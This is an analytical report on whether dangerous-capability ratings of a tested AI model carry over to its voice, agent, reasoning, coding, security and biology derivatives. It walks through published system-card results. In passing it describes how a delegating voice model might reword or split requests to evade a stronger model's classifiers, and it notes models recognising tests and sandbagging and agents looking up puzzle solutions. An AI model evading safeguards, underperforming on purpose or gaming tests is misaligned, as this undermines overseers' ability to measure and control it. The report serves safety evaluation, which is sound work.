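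Google's figures are for native audio models without a separate reasoning model, and the scores have risen quickly. ComplexFuncBench tests whether a model can make a series of dependent calls to booking software, and Google converted the benchmark's written prompts to speech. The September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio scored 66.0%, the December version 71.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 90.8%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 recordings, to measure reasoning from speech. Flash Live scored 95.9% on it and Step-Audio R1.1 led with 97.0%, so the benchmark has almost no room left to separate the best models.

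Flash Live scored 95.9% with thinking set to high and 70.5% with thinking set to minimal. Developers of voice products have good reason to use the faster setting, but an attacker can wait, so the higher score is the relevant one for bounding the model's capability. A team that tested the model only at the setting most customers use would underestimate it by about 25 points. More voice products may soon offer the slower setting, too. In September, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced Google's latest live voice models, one of which has a name that refers to longer thinking.

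So the gap appears to be closing, at least when the voice model has time to reason or can call a stronger model. The bounding argument still holds if Marlow Voice is as capable as Marlow, but it has no margin, because any error in Marlow's score then applies in full to Marlow Voice.

### Why general benchmarks can put models in the wrong order

A model that leads on one test can trail on another. The Flash Live card has results for the same five entries on Big Bench Audio and Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model follows instructions, stays consistent and handles spoken corrections over a long conversation.

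| Model and setting | Big Bench Audio | Audio MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 95.9% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (December 2025), high thinking | 90.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-Realtime | 83.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 81.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 70.5% | 26.8% |

Four of the ten pairs of models change order between the two tests. For example, GPT-Realtime 1.5 looks slightly weaker than GPT-Realtime on the first test and far stronger on the second. Both tests measure ordinary speech ability. Hacking and virology differ more from either test than the two tests differ from each other, so there is no reason to expect the order to hold better there.

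Google DeepMind found a mismatch of this kind in its own cybersecurity tests. It had chosen 3.1 Pro with Deep Think as its reference because that was its most generally capable system. But Deep Think did considerably worse than ordinary 3.1 Pro on these tests when adjusted for the cost of running it, and showed no sign of being better even with a lot of computing power. This did not affect the verdict on Flash Live, because Google DeepMind had tested 3.1 Pro both ways and neither version reached the level. If it had tested only the "most capable" configuration, it might have set the bound too low.

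General ability is still evidence of dangerous ability. A model that can't follow a ten-step plan to book travel will probably not manage a ten-step intrusion, and one that scores far lower than another on many different benchmarks is unlikely to be better at a dangerous task. This inference is less reliable when the gap is small or the training was specialised. OpenAI's comparison for GPT-Live-1 would be strong evidence if the model trailed by 40 points on five demanding tests, but weak evidence if it trailed by three. A reviewer who can ask for only one thing should probably ask for both models' scores on a sample of tasks from the dangerous area itself.

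### When the tests got too little out of the stronger model

A bound also fails if the testers underestimated the stronger model. Marlow scored 48 against a threshold of 60, and Marlow Voice is five points behind. If an attacker finds prompts and tools that raise both scores by 20 points, Marlow reaches 68 and Marlow Voice reaches 63. Both are then over the threshold, even though Marlow Voice is still weaker than Marlow.

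As a rule of thumb, the bound holds as long as the shortfall in elicitation is smaller than the parent's distance below the threshold plus the derivative's distance below the parent. Here that sum is 12 + 5 = 17 points. If a developer publishes neither distance, outsiders can't tell how large an error would overturn the verdict.

OpenAI tried seriously to elicit GPT-4o's full capabilities, using custom training where relevant, including for the version that answered biology questions without refusing. Even so, its software engineering result used the best publicly available supporting software "at the time", and that software has improved a great deal since 2024. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its August results for 3.7 Flash that test settings may bring out less manipulative ability than a real attacker would. It also found that the model could recognise when it was being tested, which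 would make sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) easier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now gives sandbagging its own heading in the biology section.

An error in the reference model's tests affects every verdict that relies on them. Flash Live relied on the tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, as did an earlier edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* and, in part, the August edition. If those tests turned out to have missed a serious cybersecurity skill, Google would have to reconsider all of these products at once. This is a reason to put more effort into testing the reference model. It is also the best argument for the bounding approach, because one very thorough evaluation may be more useful than five hurried ones.

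### Delegation

A voice model that is weak on its own can still give users access to a strong model's capabilities if it can call that model. Suppose Marlow Voice cannot finish any intrusion task, but its maker lets it pass difficult questions to Marlow Max, a text model rated High in cybersecurity. A user who asks for a working attack could get Marlow Max's answer through Marlow Voice, unless a safeguard stops it. Some of the answer may be lost when Marlow Voice relays it, and code is awkward to read aloud. But testing Marlow Voice with Marlow Max disconnected would not test the product people use.

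When a question needs web search, longer reasoning or several steps with tools, GPT-Live-1 hands it to GPT-5.5, keeps talking, and works the result into the conversation. It uses GPT-5.5 Thinking at the medium and high settings and GPT-5.5 Instant at the lowest. GPT-Live-1 mini can call only GPT-5.5 Instant. People Matters reported that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. So the finding that GPT-Live-1 could not plausibly be High applies only to the voice model, and the complete product can draw on a model that is High.

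OpenAI doesn't hide this, and its argument is sensibly structured. If the voice model answers by itself, it is too weak to be dangerous, and if it delegates, the stronger model's safeguards apply. GPT-5.5's safeguards include stricter classifiers for cybersecurity risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. The "without delegation" finding helps the argument because it also covers cases where GPT-5.5 refuses. The voice model may then try to answer from its own knowledge, which should be too limited to be dangerous.

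The argument is weakest where the voice model passes requests to GPT-5.5, whose safeguards were built around people typing to it directly. The voice model might reword a request and drop the phrase that would have set off a classifier, or split one suspicious task into several harmless-looking ones and combine the answers afterwards. OpenAI has addressed some of this. The two models share the conversation's context, the monitoring and account enforcement used for text also apply to voice, and automated monitors can end a call that appears harmful. Delegation also helps with the problem of speed, since the voice model can keep talking to the user while a slower check runs on GPT-5.5's work.

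OpenAI has not published a test of whether GPT-5.5's biology and cybersecurity safeguards work as well on delegated requests as on typed ones. It did run the card's content-safety evaluations with delegation switched on, and GPT-Live-1 mostly matched or beat its predecessor. But those evaluations covered topics such as self-harm and emotional reliance, so good results are weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker who wants help with an exploit. The card therefore includes a capability finding for the voice model alone and content-safety results for the combined system, but no catastrophic-risk test of the combined system, which is what customers use.

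The stronger model can also change, because OpenAI plans to connect GPT-Live to newer reasoning models as it releases them. If OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 with Astra, the July finding would still be true as written because it excludes delegation, but callers could reach a model rated Critical in cybersecurity through GPT-Live. OpenAI's promise to reassess covers additional tools, and the card contains no similar promise about a new background model.

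## Testing agents and longer reasoning built on a tested model

OpenAI's cybersecurity argument for GPT-Live-1 depended on the voice model having no tools of its own. By contrast, several products that OpenAI and Google released in 2025 let a model browse the web, use a terminal (a command line for running programs) or think for longer. Some of them are agents, which carry out a task over many steps and choose which tool to use next. The developers repeated at least some of their dangerous-capability tests on each product, so the results give some idea of when a reused verdict would have been wrong.

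### Deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it runs on an early version of o3 that the company trained further on browsing tasks. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish a verdict on o3 until April, two months after the deep research card, so there was no verdict on o3 to carry over. The closest was for o3-mini, a smaller related model, which OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated Medium in persuasion, in model autonomy and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Low in cybersecurity.

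Deep research came out Medium in all four areas. It was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity.

OpenAI ran many of the tests both with and without browsing. In each hacking puzzle, the model had 12 attempts to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text.

| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, high-school level | 82% | 92% |
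| Hacking puzzles, college level | 55% | 91% |
| Hacking puzzles, professional level | 47% | 70% |
| Hands-on knowledge for making a biological threat | 68% | 72% |
| Finding the error in a laboratory protocol | 27% | 28% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (multiple choice) | 87% | 90% |
| Fixing real software faults | 68% | 68% |
| Machine-learning competitions, bronze medal or better | 11% | 11% |

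Browsing greatly raised the model's scores on hacking puzzles and hardly raised its other scores, but the hacking gain seems to have come largely from solutions posted online. The puzzles came from public competitions, and OpenAI's testers found many attempts in which the model had looked up a crucial step or the hidden string itself. OpenAI calls this contamination. When it removed those attempts, the success rate for a single try fell from 62.9% to 59.1% at high-school level, from 56.8% to 39% at college level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level. The remaining difference between browsing and no browsing was within the margin of error.

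OpenAI concluded that browsing might not have improved the model's hacking ability. That is probably right for new targets, which have no published solution, but less clear for old ones. Attackers often use flaws already described online, and a model that can find and apply those descriptions is useful to them. The filter may also have removed some attempts that would have succeeded without the hint, which would make the corrected scores too low. Neither point affects the verdict, because deep research stayed below High even with every contaminated attempt included.

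The cybersecurity rating rose from Low to Medium because the underlying model was better, not because of browsing. With browsing off, deep research still scored nearly three times as high as o1, an earlier reasoning model, on the college-level puzzles. A product team that treated deep research as an existing model plus a browser, and reused the Low rating, would have been wrong mainly because the model itself had improved.

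In biology, OpenAI found that deep research could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, and that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would have been rated High. On 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, a version without the final safety training scored 62% with browsing, 21 points above GPT-4o. Browsing helped the model find useful information, but the answers were not online. Experts from the firm Signature Science used the model to work through 31 scenarios for designing new threats, none of which reached High.

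The Medium rating for autonomy came mainly from the model's score of 68% on a test on software faults, 20 points above o1's. The model did poorly on tests closer to real AI research. One of those tests asked it to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own engineers, and OpenAI ran it only with browsing off because it feared leaking its code onto the internet. Google later left two tasks out of an AI research test for a similar reason. Such precautions make agents harder to judge, because testers may have to disconnect the tool that makes the product more capable.

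Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published the system card weeks after releasing deep research. OpenAI says that it had completed its catastrophic-risk tests before releasing the product to Pro subscribers, and that it used the time before the wider release to probe selected risks further. Even so, Pro subscribers spent those weeks using a model whose cybersecurity rating had gone up, while the most recent published rating was o3-mini's Low.

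### How tools and time raise performance

A tool can make a system more capable without changing the model's weights, and browsing is the simplest example. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, o3 answered 49% correctly from memory and 95% with browsing, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) and the later card for ChatGPT agent.

On the questions about hands-on knowledge for making a biological threat, browsing raised o3's score by only seven points and did not improve the smaller o4-mini's. Much of that knowledge comes from doing the work, so it was hard to find online. How much a tool helps therefore depends on why the model fails without it. A browser may remove the obstacle completely if Marlow lacks a fact that is on the web, but it will do little if nobody has written the fact down.

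A terminal also helps by letting a model detect and correct its mistakes. Suppose Marlow must complete 20 steps of an intrusion, and any uncorrected error ends the attempt. At 95% reliability per step, it finishes about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). If running each command, reading the error message and trying again raises that reliability to 99%, it finishes about 82% of the time. The improvement per step looks minor, and a test made of single questions might miss it.

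More time also allows more attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Deep research solved about 18% of the professional hacking puzzles per try. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, it would have solved about 90% of them in 12 tries. With browsing off, it actually solved 47%, presumably because some puzzles were too hard for it however often it tried.

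Extra attempts help most when the model can check which one worked. This is easy in a hacking puzzle, where success means finding a hidden string. In laboratory biology, the person following the model's instructions may need weeks to discover that the instructions were wrong. Longer reasoning will therefore probably raise cybersecurity scores sooner than it increases practical help with a pathogen, although the model can also use the time to check a protocol against published ones.

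Developers also trained the model further for each of these products, so none of them shows the effect of an added feature alone. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing one model with browsing off and on, because the weights stay the same.

Whether a verdict carries over also depends on which tools the parent model had during testing. o3 took its cybersecurity tests on a Linux machine with standard attack tools installed, so its cybersecurity verdict already reflected what it could do with a terminal. Adding a terminal to a product based on o3 shouldn't change that verdict much, and OpenAI soon had a chance to check this.

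### ChatGPT agent

In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 to be below High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, though it again described its models as on the cusp of High in biology. On 17 July 2025, it began releasing ChatGPT agent, a new model in the o3 family. The agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier product that controls a web browser with a mouse and keyboard. It also had a terminal with limited network access and could connect to services such as Google Drive. This time the system card came out on the same day as the product, based on the release date quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*.

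OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company would treat the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met the definition of High.

Scores in OpenAI's own biology testing had barely changed. A version of the agent trained not to refuse did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It scored highest of the models tested on finding errors in laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. On the hands-on knowledge questions, it fell short of the experts' consensus score of 80%.

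Eight outside experts from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, concluded that the agent was about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required finding and combining several sources. They gave it ten very hard biology questions of that kind. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. This suggests the agent is better, but the evidence is thin, because an agent no better than o3 would still have got four or more right about one time in twenty. The questions were also chosen because o3 usually got them wrong, which favours the agent in the comparison.

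An accident during SecureBio's work is some evidence that the extra steps mattered. Partway through, the agent stopped making long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio asked in that period.

Seven other specialists each spent three to five hours with the version trained not to refuse. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, and put it near expert level on questions that required no tools. It was weaker when it had to act, partly because of technical faults. They thought it could do days of research in minutes for someone with laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

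OpenAI separately asked people without biology training to answer quizzes about producing anthrax or the toxin abrin, with and without the agent. Average scores on the abrin quiz were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, they were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. The experiment was large enough to detect only a big effect, and the agent had its safeguards on. The results suggest that the agent didn't help novices dramatically with safeguards on, but they are weak evidence of what the model could do without them.

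In cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the agent performed about as well as o3, and OpenAI rated it below High in both. That fits the expectation about the terminal. But for the hacking puzzles, OpenAI relied on results without browsing so that the agent couldn't look up solutions. Those results don't show what the agent could do with the browser and terminal together.

OpenAI changed the biology verdict because its earlier models were already close to High, and it believed that a series of small gains could take a model over the threshold even if each gain looked minor. It could easily have defended carrying over o3's verdict with most of the individual scores, but doing so would have hidden the trend.

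OpenAI put two automated monitors on all of the agent's traffic, one to detect biology and another to judge whether the content was dangerous. On a deliberately difficult test set, about 35% of what the second monitor flagged was harmless enough to allow. Such false alarms would mostly affect biologists doing ordinary work. OpenAI's caution still seems reasonable, because the model was close to the threshold and the alternative was to risk helping someone make a biological weapon.

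### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. This report treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as its parent model. Google (2025) found in its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models that 2.5 Pro had reached no Critical Capability Level.

According to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google ran the full set of tests again instead of reusing that verdict, because of "exceptional differences" between the two models. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Deep Think scored 60.7% and 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 34.8% and 21.6%. Thinking time doesn't explain all of the improvement, since Google had also trained Deep Think with new methods and given it a collection of good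 solutions to mathematics problems.

The dangerous-capability results were much less uniform:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and Google could not yet decide whether it had reached the Critical Capability Level itself.
- **Cybersecurity.** 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, and Deep Think remained there. It solved all 13 of Google's medium-difficulty challenges, a record for the company's models, but only 3 of the 13 hard ones.
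- **AI research.** Deep Think did about as well as 2.5 Pro overall, better on some tasks and worse on others.
- **Deceptive alignment** (the ability to evade human oversight). It improved on 2.5 Pro but stayed below the levels.

A model can therefore nearly double its score in competition mathematics without making overall progress on AI research tasks. Someone who predicted the other results from the mathematics score would have expected too much progress on AI research and might have missed the weapons finding, which mattered most.

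That finding came largely from 15 internal and external experts, who worked through what an attacker with few resources would need to do. They judged that Deep Think helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of the process. Google added this exercise specially for Deep Think, and the same experts might have raised concerns about 2.5 Pro if they had examined it as closely. But Deep Think also beat every earlier Gemini model on all the multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmarks that Google reported, so at least part of the apparent increase in capability was probably real.

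Google released Deep Think with extra safeguards instead of waiting for a firm answer, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Google had tested a preliminary version with a slightly different thinking prompt and judged that the difference did not matter. Larger changes in thinking time might matter. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* describes another version of Deep Think that took hours over the Olympiad problems and performed at gold-medal level, while the faster public version reached bronze. Google gave the slower version only to selected mathematicians and researchers. A verdict on a reasoning model should state how long the model had to think, because the developer can later raise that limit without retraining.

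### When the verdict stayed the same

Operator is the best example of a partial re-test that left the verdict unchanged. OpenAI built it by training GPT-4o further, including in reasoning, and released it in January 2025 as an agent that looks at screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) carried over GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion (Medium) and cybersecurity (Low). OpenAI then identified two tests that computer use could plausibly affect. One covered the use of online biology tools, such as software for predicting protein structures, and the other the acquisition of money and computing power without human help. OpenAI adapted both tests to Operator's screen and mouse, and rated Operator Low in both areas, the same as GPT-4o.

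Operator succeeded 1% of the time on the biology tasks. On one task, it reached the right page of a genetic database in all ten attempts but always misread or miscounted the long string of letters. It had similar trouble with passwords and code. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. So a new way of acting can make a model worse at a task, at least for a while.

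A low rating that depends on the agent's poor vision might not last, though. When OpenAI gave Operator more detailed instructions, its success at one software-loading task rose from 0% to 90%. A better model using the same interface could overcome many of these problems, and OpenAI supplied one four months later, when it announced in an addendum to the o3 card that Operator in ChatGPT would now run on a version of o3 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI noted that the new Operator had o3's coding ability but no native access to a coding environment or terminal.

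That is a real restriction, but an agent with a browser can get around part of it. In one of its January tests, OpenAI had sent Operator to Colab, a Google website that runs code. Whether an agent has a terminal therefore depends partly on which websites it can open.

Anthropic's verdict also did not change in October 2024, when it introduced computer use, a similar ability to operate a computer from screenshots, with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model remained at AI Safety Level 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) links each level to a set of measures for training and deploying models safely, so keeping the level meant that Anthropic saw no need for stricter measures. This case is weaker evidence about tools than Operator is, because the model and the feature changed together and a model can improve a good deal within one level.

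### Telling new capability from new caution

A verdict can change because the model became more capable, because the testing was more thorough, or because the developer changed its categories. Only the first reason means that the parent model's verdict would have been wrong for the derivative.

Deep research's cybersecurity rating is the one that most clearly reflects an improvement in the model itself. OpenAI used the same framework and the same kind of test as before, and the score rose sharply even with browsing off.

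OpenAI's biology ratings show that a label can change while the finding behind it stays the same. In February, OpenAI rated deep research Medium because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. In April, it reported the same finding about o3, in almost the same words, but rated o3 below High. Between the two ratings, the company had adopted version 2 of its framework, which has no Medium level.

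Comparing scores across system cards can also mislead. Between the o3 and ChatGPT agent cards, OpenAI replaced many of its hacking puzzles with harder ones, on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. Comparing the agent's new score with o3's published one would have made the agent look far weaker than o3. OpenAI avoided this by running o3 again on the new set. It also lowered an earlier o3 score for finding errors in protocols after further work to remove contamination.

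Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025, but Google DeepMind later placed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, below it. The newer model may have been less useful for making weapons, but a change in the tests or in the experts' judgement seems at least as likely.

Testers can address this by retesting the parent alongside the derivative, with the same questions, tools and time limit, and the same experts if possible. If both now cross the threshold, the old verdict on the parent needs correcting too. If only the derivative crosses it, the new tools or training are the likely cause.

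Reusing a precautionary verdict requires particular care. Suppose OpenAI made a voice version of ChatGPT agent and showed that it was slightly weaker in biology. That would not justify rating the voice version below High, because nobody had established how far the agent was above or below the threshold. OpenAI would have to either keep the High safeguards and check that they worked in speech, or finish the biology tests that the precautionary decision had let it leave incomplete.

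## Testing coding, security and biology versions of a tested model

Browsing and longer reasoning help a model make better use of what it already knows, but further training for a profession can give it knowledge and skills it lacked. Training in programming, computer security or biology may raise the abilities that dangerous-capability tests measure, so a low-risk verdict on the original model becomes a poor guide to the specialized version.

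OpenAI has released coding, security and biology versions of its models and repeated many of the tests on them. The results give a fair idea of where reusing the original model's verdict would have been wrong.

### The first four Codex models

Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. Its first model, codex-1, released in May 2025, was a version of o3 trained for software engineering. Because o3 was below High in every area, the exemption in OpenAI's framework for fine-tuned products ordinarily applied.

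When it introduced GPT-5-Codex in September, OpenAI referred readers to GPT-5's system card for the assessment of dangerous capabilities. It explained that the extra training data emphasised a human-like coding style, to make the model more usable. OpenAI kept GPT-5's High verdict in biology and judged the new model stronger than its predecessors in cybersecurity, but still below High.

The point about style is reasonable if the training changed only how the code looks. But a developer's reason for training a model is weak evidence of what else the training does. For example, learning to read unfamiliar programs and find their faults is also useful for breaking into them.

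GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which followed in November, was OpenAI's first model trained to condense its earlier work when it runs out of room and then continue, so it can work through millions of tokens (short pieces of text) on one task. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), it scored 76% on hacking puzzles, up from 27% for GPT-5 in August. OpenAI judged it below the High threshold for cybersecurity but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. By December, the company was planning and testing as though each new model might cross it.

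The two scores don't isolate the effect of the coding training, because the general model had also changed from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. OpenAI named longer autonomous work as a particular reason for recent gains. Still, anyone who judged the new coding model by GPT-5's August result would have relied on a score about a third as high as that model's own.

GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2, came out in December. OpenAI described its cybersecurity abilities as significantly stronger, and again placed it below High.

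| Coding version | General model of the same generation | Verdict on the coding version | Cybersecurity results |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 (May 2025) | o3: below High in biology and cybersecurity | Same as o3 | o3's own, obtained with a terminal |
| GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) | GPT-5: High in biology, below High in cybersecurity | Same as GPT-5 | GPT-5 had scored 27% on hacking puzzles; OpenAI called the coding version stronger than its predecessors |
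| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.1: High in biology, below High in cybersecurity | Same as GPT-5.1 | 76% on hacking puzzles |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | GPT-5.2: High in biology, below High in cybersecurity | Same as GPT-5.2 | 87% on CVE-Bench, a test with real web-application flaws |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | None | High in biology (reused, with four tests rerun); treated as High in cybersecurity (new) | 90% on CVE-Bench; level with GPT-5.2-Codex on hacking puzzles |

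### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) was the company's first to treat a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It had a test for each:

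- **Professional-level hacking puzzles** measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws. OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeds.
- **Cyber Range** measures whether a model can carry out a whole operation in a simulated network.
- **CVE-Bench** measures consistency. The model has to find and exploit flaws in web applications from the outside, without seeing the source code, and its score is the average success rate of single attempts.

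GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests, but it scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on two of them. The models tied on the hacking puzzles, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench to the older model's 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three of 102 attempts and could easily be due to chance. Since the models tied on the puzzles, GPT-5.2-Codex must have missed the threshold on CVE-Bench, Cyber Range or both. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the operational consistency required for High.

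A derivative model can tie with its parent on the puzzles and still be more consistent. A model that solves a puzzle on one try in four will solve it at least once in 12 tries about 97% of the time (1 − 0.75^12), so doubling its reliability through further training would barely change the puzzle score. A reviewer comparing the two models should therefore also ask for the success rate on single attempts.

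OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. Both earlier models were below High in cybersecurity. Carrying over either verdict would have put the new model below High too, and OpenAI would have released it without the safeguards it decided the model needed. OpenAI also treated this specialised model as High before any general-purpose model. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking to compare it with. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published a month later, describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, which built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex.

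OpenAI changed its verdict at least partly out of caution, because it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High but could no longer rule that out. It considers good results on all three tests necessary for High capability, but not sufficient. The puzzles have attack paths scripted in advance, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones.

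That qualification is easy to overlook. Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model the company's first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". A product team that remembered only the post might mistake the precautionary rating for a measured result.

In biology, OpenAI reused the High verdict but also reran four tests. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological threat. Like the other models OpenAI tested, it scored below the median expert on fixing errors in published laboratory protocols and above the median expert score of 22.1% on virology troubleshooting.

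Different refusal rates distort one of these comparisons. On the hands-on knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, so the general model looked less knowledgeable than it was. OpenAI corrects for this when it reaches a verdict, as it did with Astra. Without that correction, a tester could mistake fewer refusals for more knowledge, or miss a real gain in knowledge because the derivative refuses more often than its parent.

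### Three specialised or cheaper models from late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had documented derivative models in several ways. It published the results for GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast, cheap general model, as an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. It also published an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model, and a separate system card for GPT-6 Cyber, a security model made from Astra.

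OpenAI designed Terra for computer tasks such as filling in forms and reading invoices, rather than for a dangerous field. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers new tests of harmful requests, image input, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI also tested whether Terra, while struggling with hard hacking problems, would decline to exploit a honeypot, a deliberately tempting target.

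These tests are useful if Astra's Critical label in cybersecurity carries over to Terra, because safety there depends entirely on the safeguards. They are much less useful for AI self-improvement, where Astra was rated below High, because a model can stay within every limit and still be very good at research engineering.

Terra's lower price is not enough to show that it is less capable than Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that Terra performed on par with Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks done on a computer, at a tenth of Astra's price per token. Astra may still be far better at AI research, but showing that Terra is weaker there would require results from that area.

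The two biology models differ in how much their assessments reuse earlier test results. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the earlier one, from GPT-5.5 and gave access only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. As intended, it beat GPT-5.5 on beneficial biology tasks. OpenAI left out test results for other areas, saying the model's capabilities there were comparable to GPT-5.5's and it had received the same safety training.

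That division of effort is sensible, because training on medicinal chemistry is unlikely to make a model much better at breaking into networks, and GPT-5.5 was already High in cybersecurity. But outsiders can't check the finding of "comparable" without at least a few scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has separate sections on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The biology section covers eight tests. Four are question sets about laboratory work and hazardous knowledge, the kind OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is High. In the other four, the model predicts or analyses how proteins and viruses behave. These tasks seem closer to the expert design work in OpenAI's definition of Critical, which is the threshold that matters for a biology version of a model already treated as High.

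GPT-6 Cyber is the clearest example of a model trained in the dangerous field itself. OpenAI released it on 5 November to a small group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, reports that OpenAI rated it Critical, one threshold above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

The capability half of Astra's verdict carries over to GPT-6 Cyber, because a version trained to be better at hacking than a Critical model is surely Critical too. Outside testing supports the verdict on Astra. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Astra, with its cybersecurity safeguards off, broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in.

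The safeguards half can't carry over in the same way, because refusals were part of OpenAI's case for releasing Astra. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company trains its Cyber models to refuse less on tasks that can serve both attackers and defenders. Refusing less is part of the product's purpose, so OpenAI has to control the risk in other ways. It restricts who can use the model and, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. An argument that Astra is safe for the general public to use doesn't show that these controls are good enough, which is a strong reason for a separate system card.

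### Why reusing a low verdict is riskier

OpenAI has carried High verdicts from model to model with little fuss. It treated the whole GPT-5 series as High in biology, and after GPT-5.3-Codex it made the same assumption in cybersecurity for many later models. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT in August 2026, for example, it treated both as High in each area. (The July versions stayed in Codex, so each name referred to two different models at once, and a verdict identified only by name would have been ambiguous.)

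This is reasonable because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose *p* is the probability that a derivative is really High. Let *C* be the cost of protecting it unnecessarily, and *L* the expected harm from releasing it without the protection it needs. Treating it as High is the better choice when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 99 times *C*, a 1% chance is enough. By the same calculation, the developer would have to be at least 99% sure that the derivative is still below the threshold to carry over a "below High" verdict and release the product with ordinary protections.

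Nobody can measure *L* well, so the formula can't determine the rating in particular cases, but it shows why "we cannot rule it out" can be a good reason to rate a model High and a very poor reason to rate it any lower.

Marlow scored 48 on the company's intrusion test, below the High threshold of 60. If the company trains it further on legal documents, the old cybersecurity verdict probably still holds, and a short check would be enough. If the company trains it to find flaws in software and sells it as Marlow Security, that training could reduce the 12-point gap, because it is meant to improve the skills the test measures. Marlow is already High in biology, and keeping that label on Marlow Security uses some computing power and annoys a few customers.

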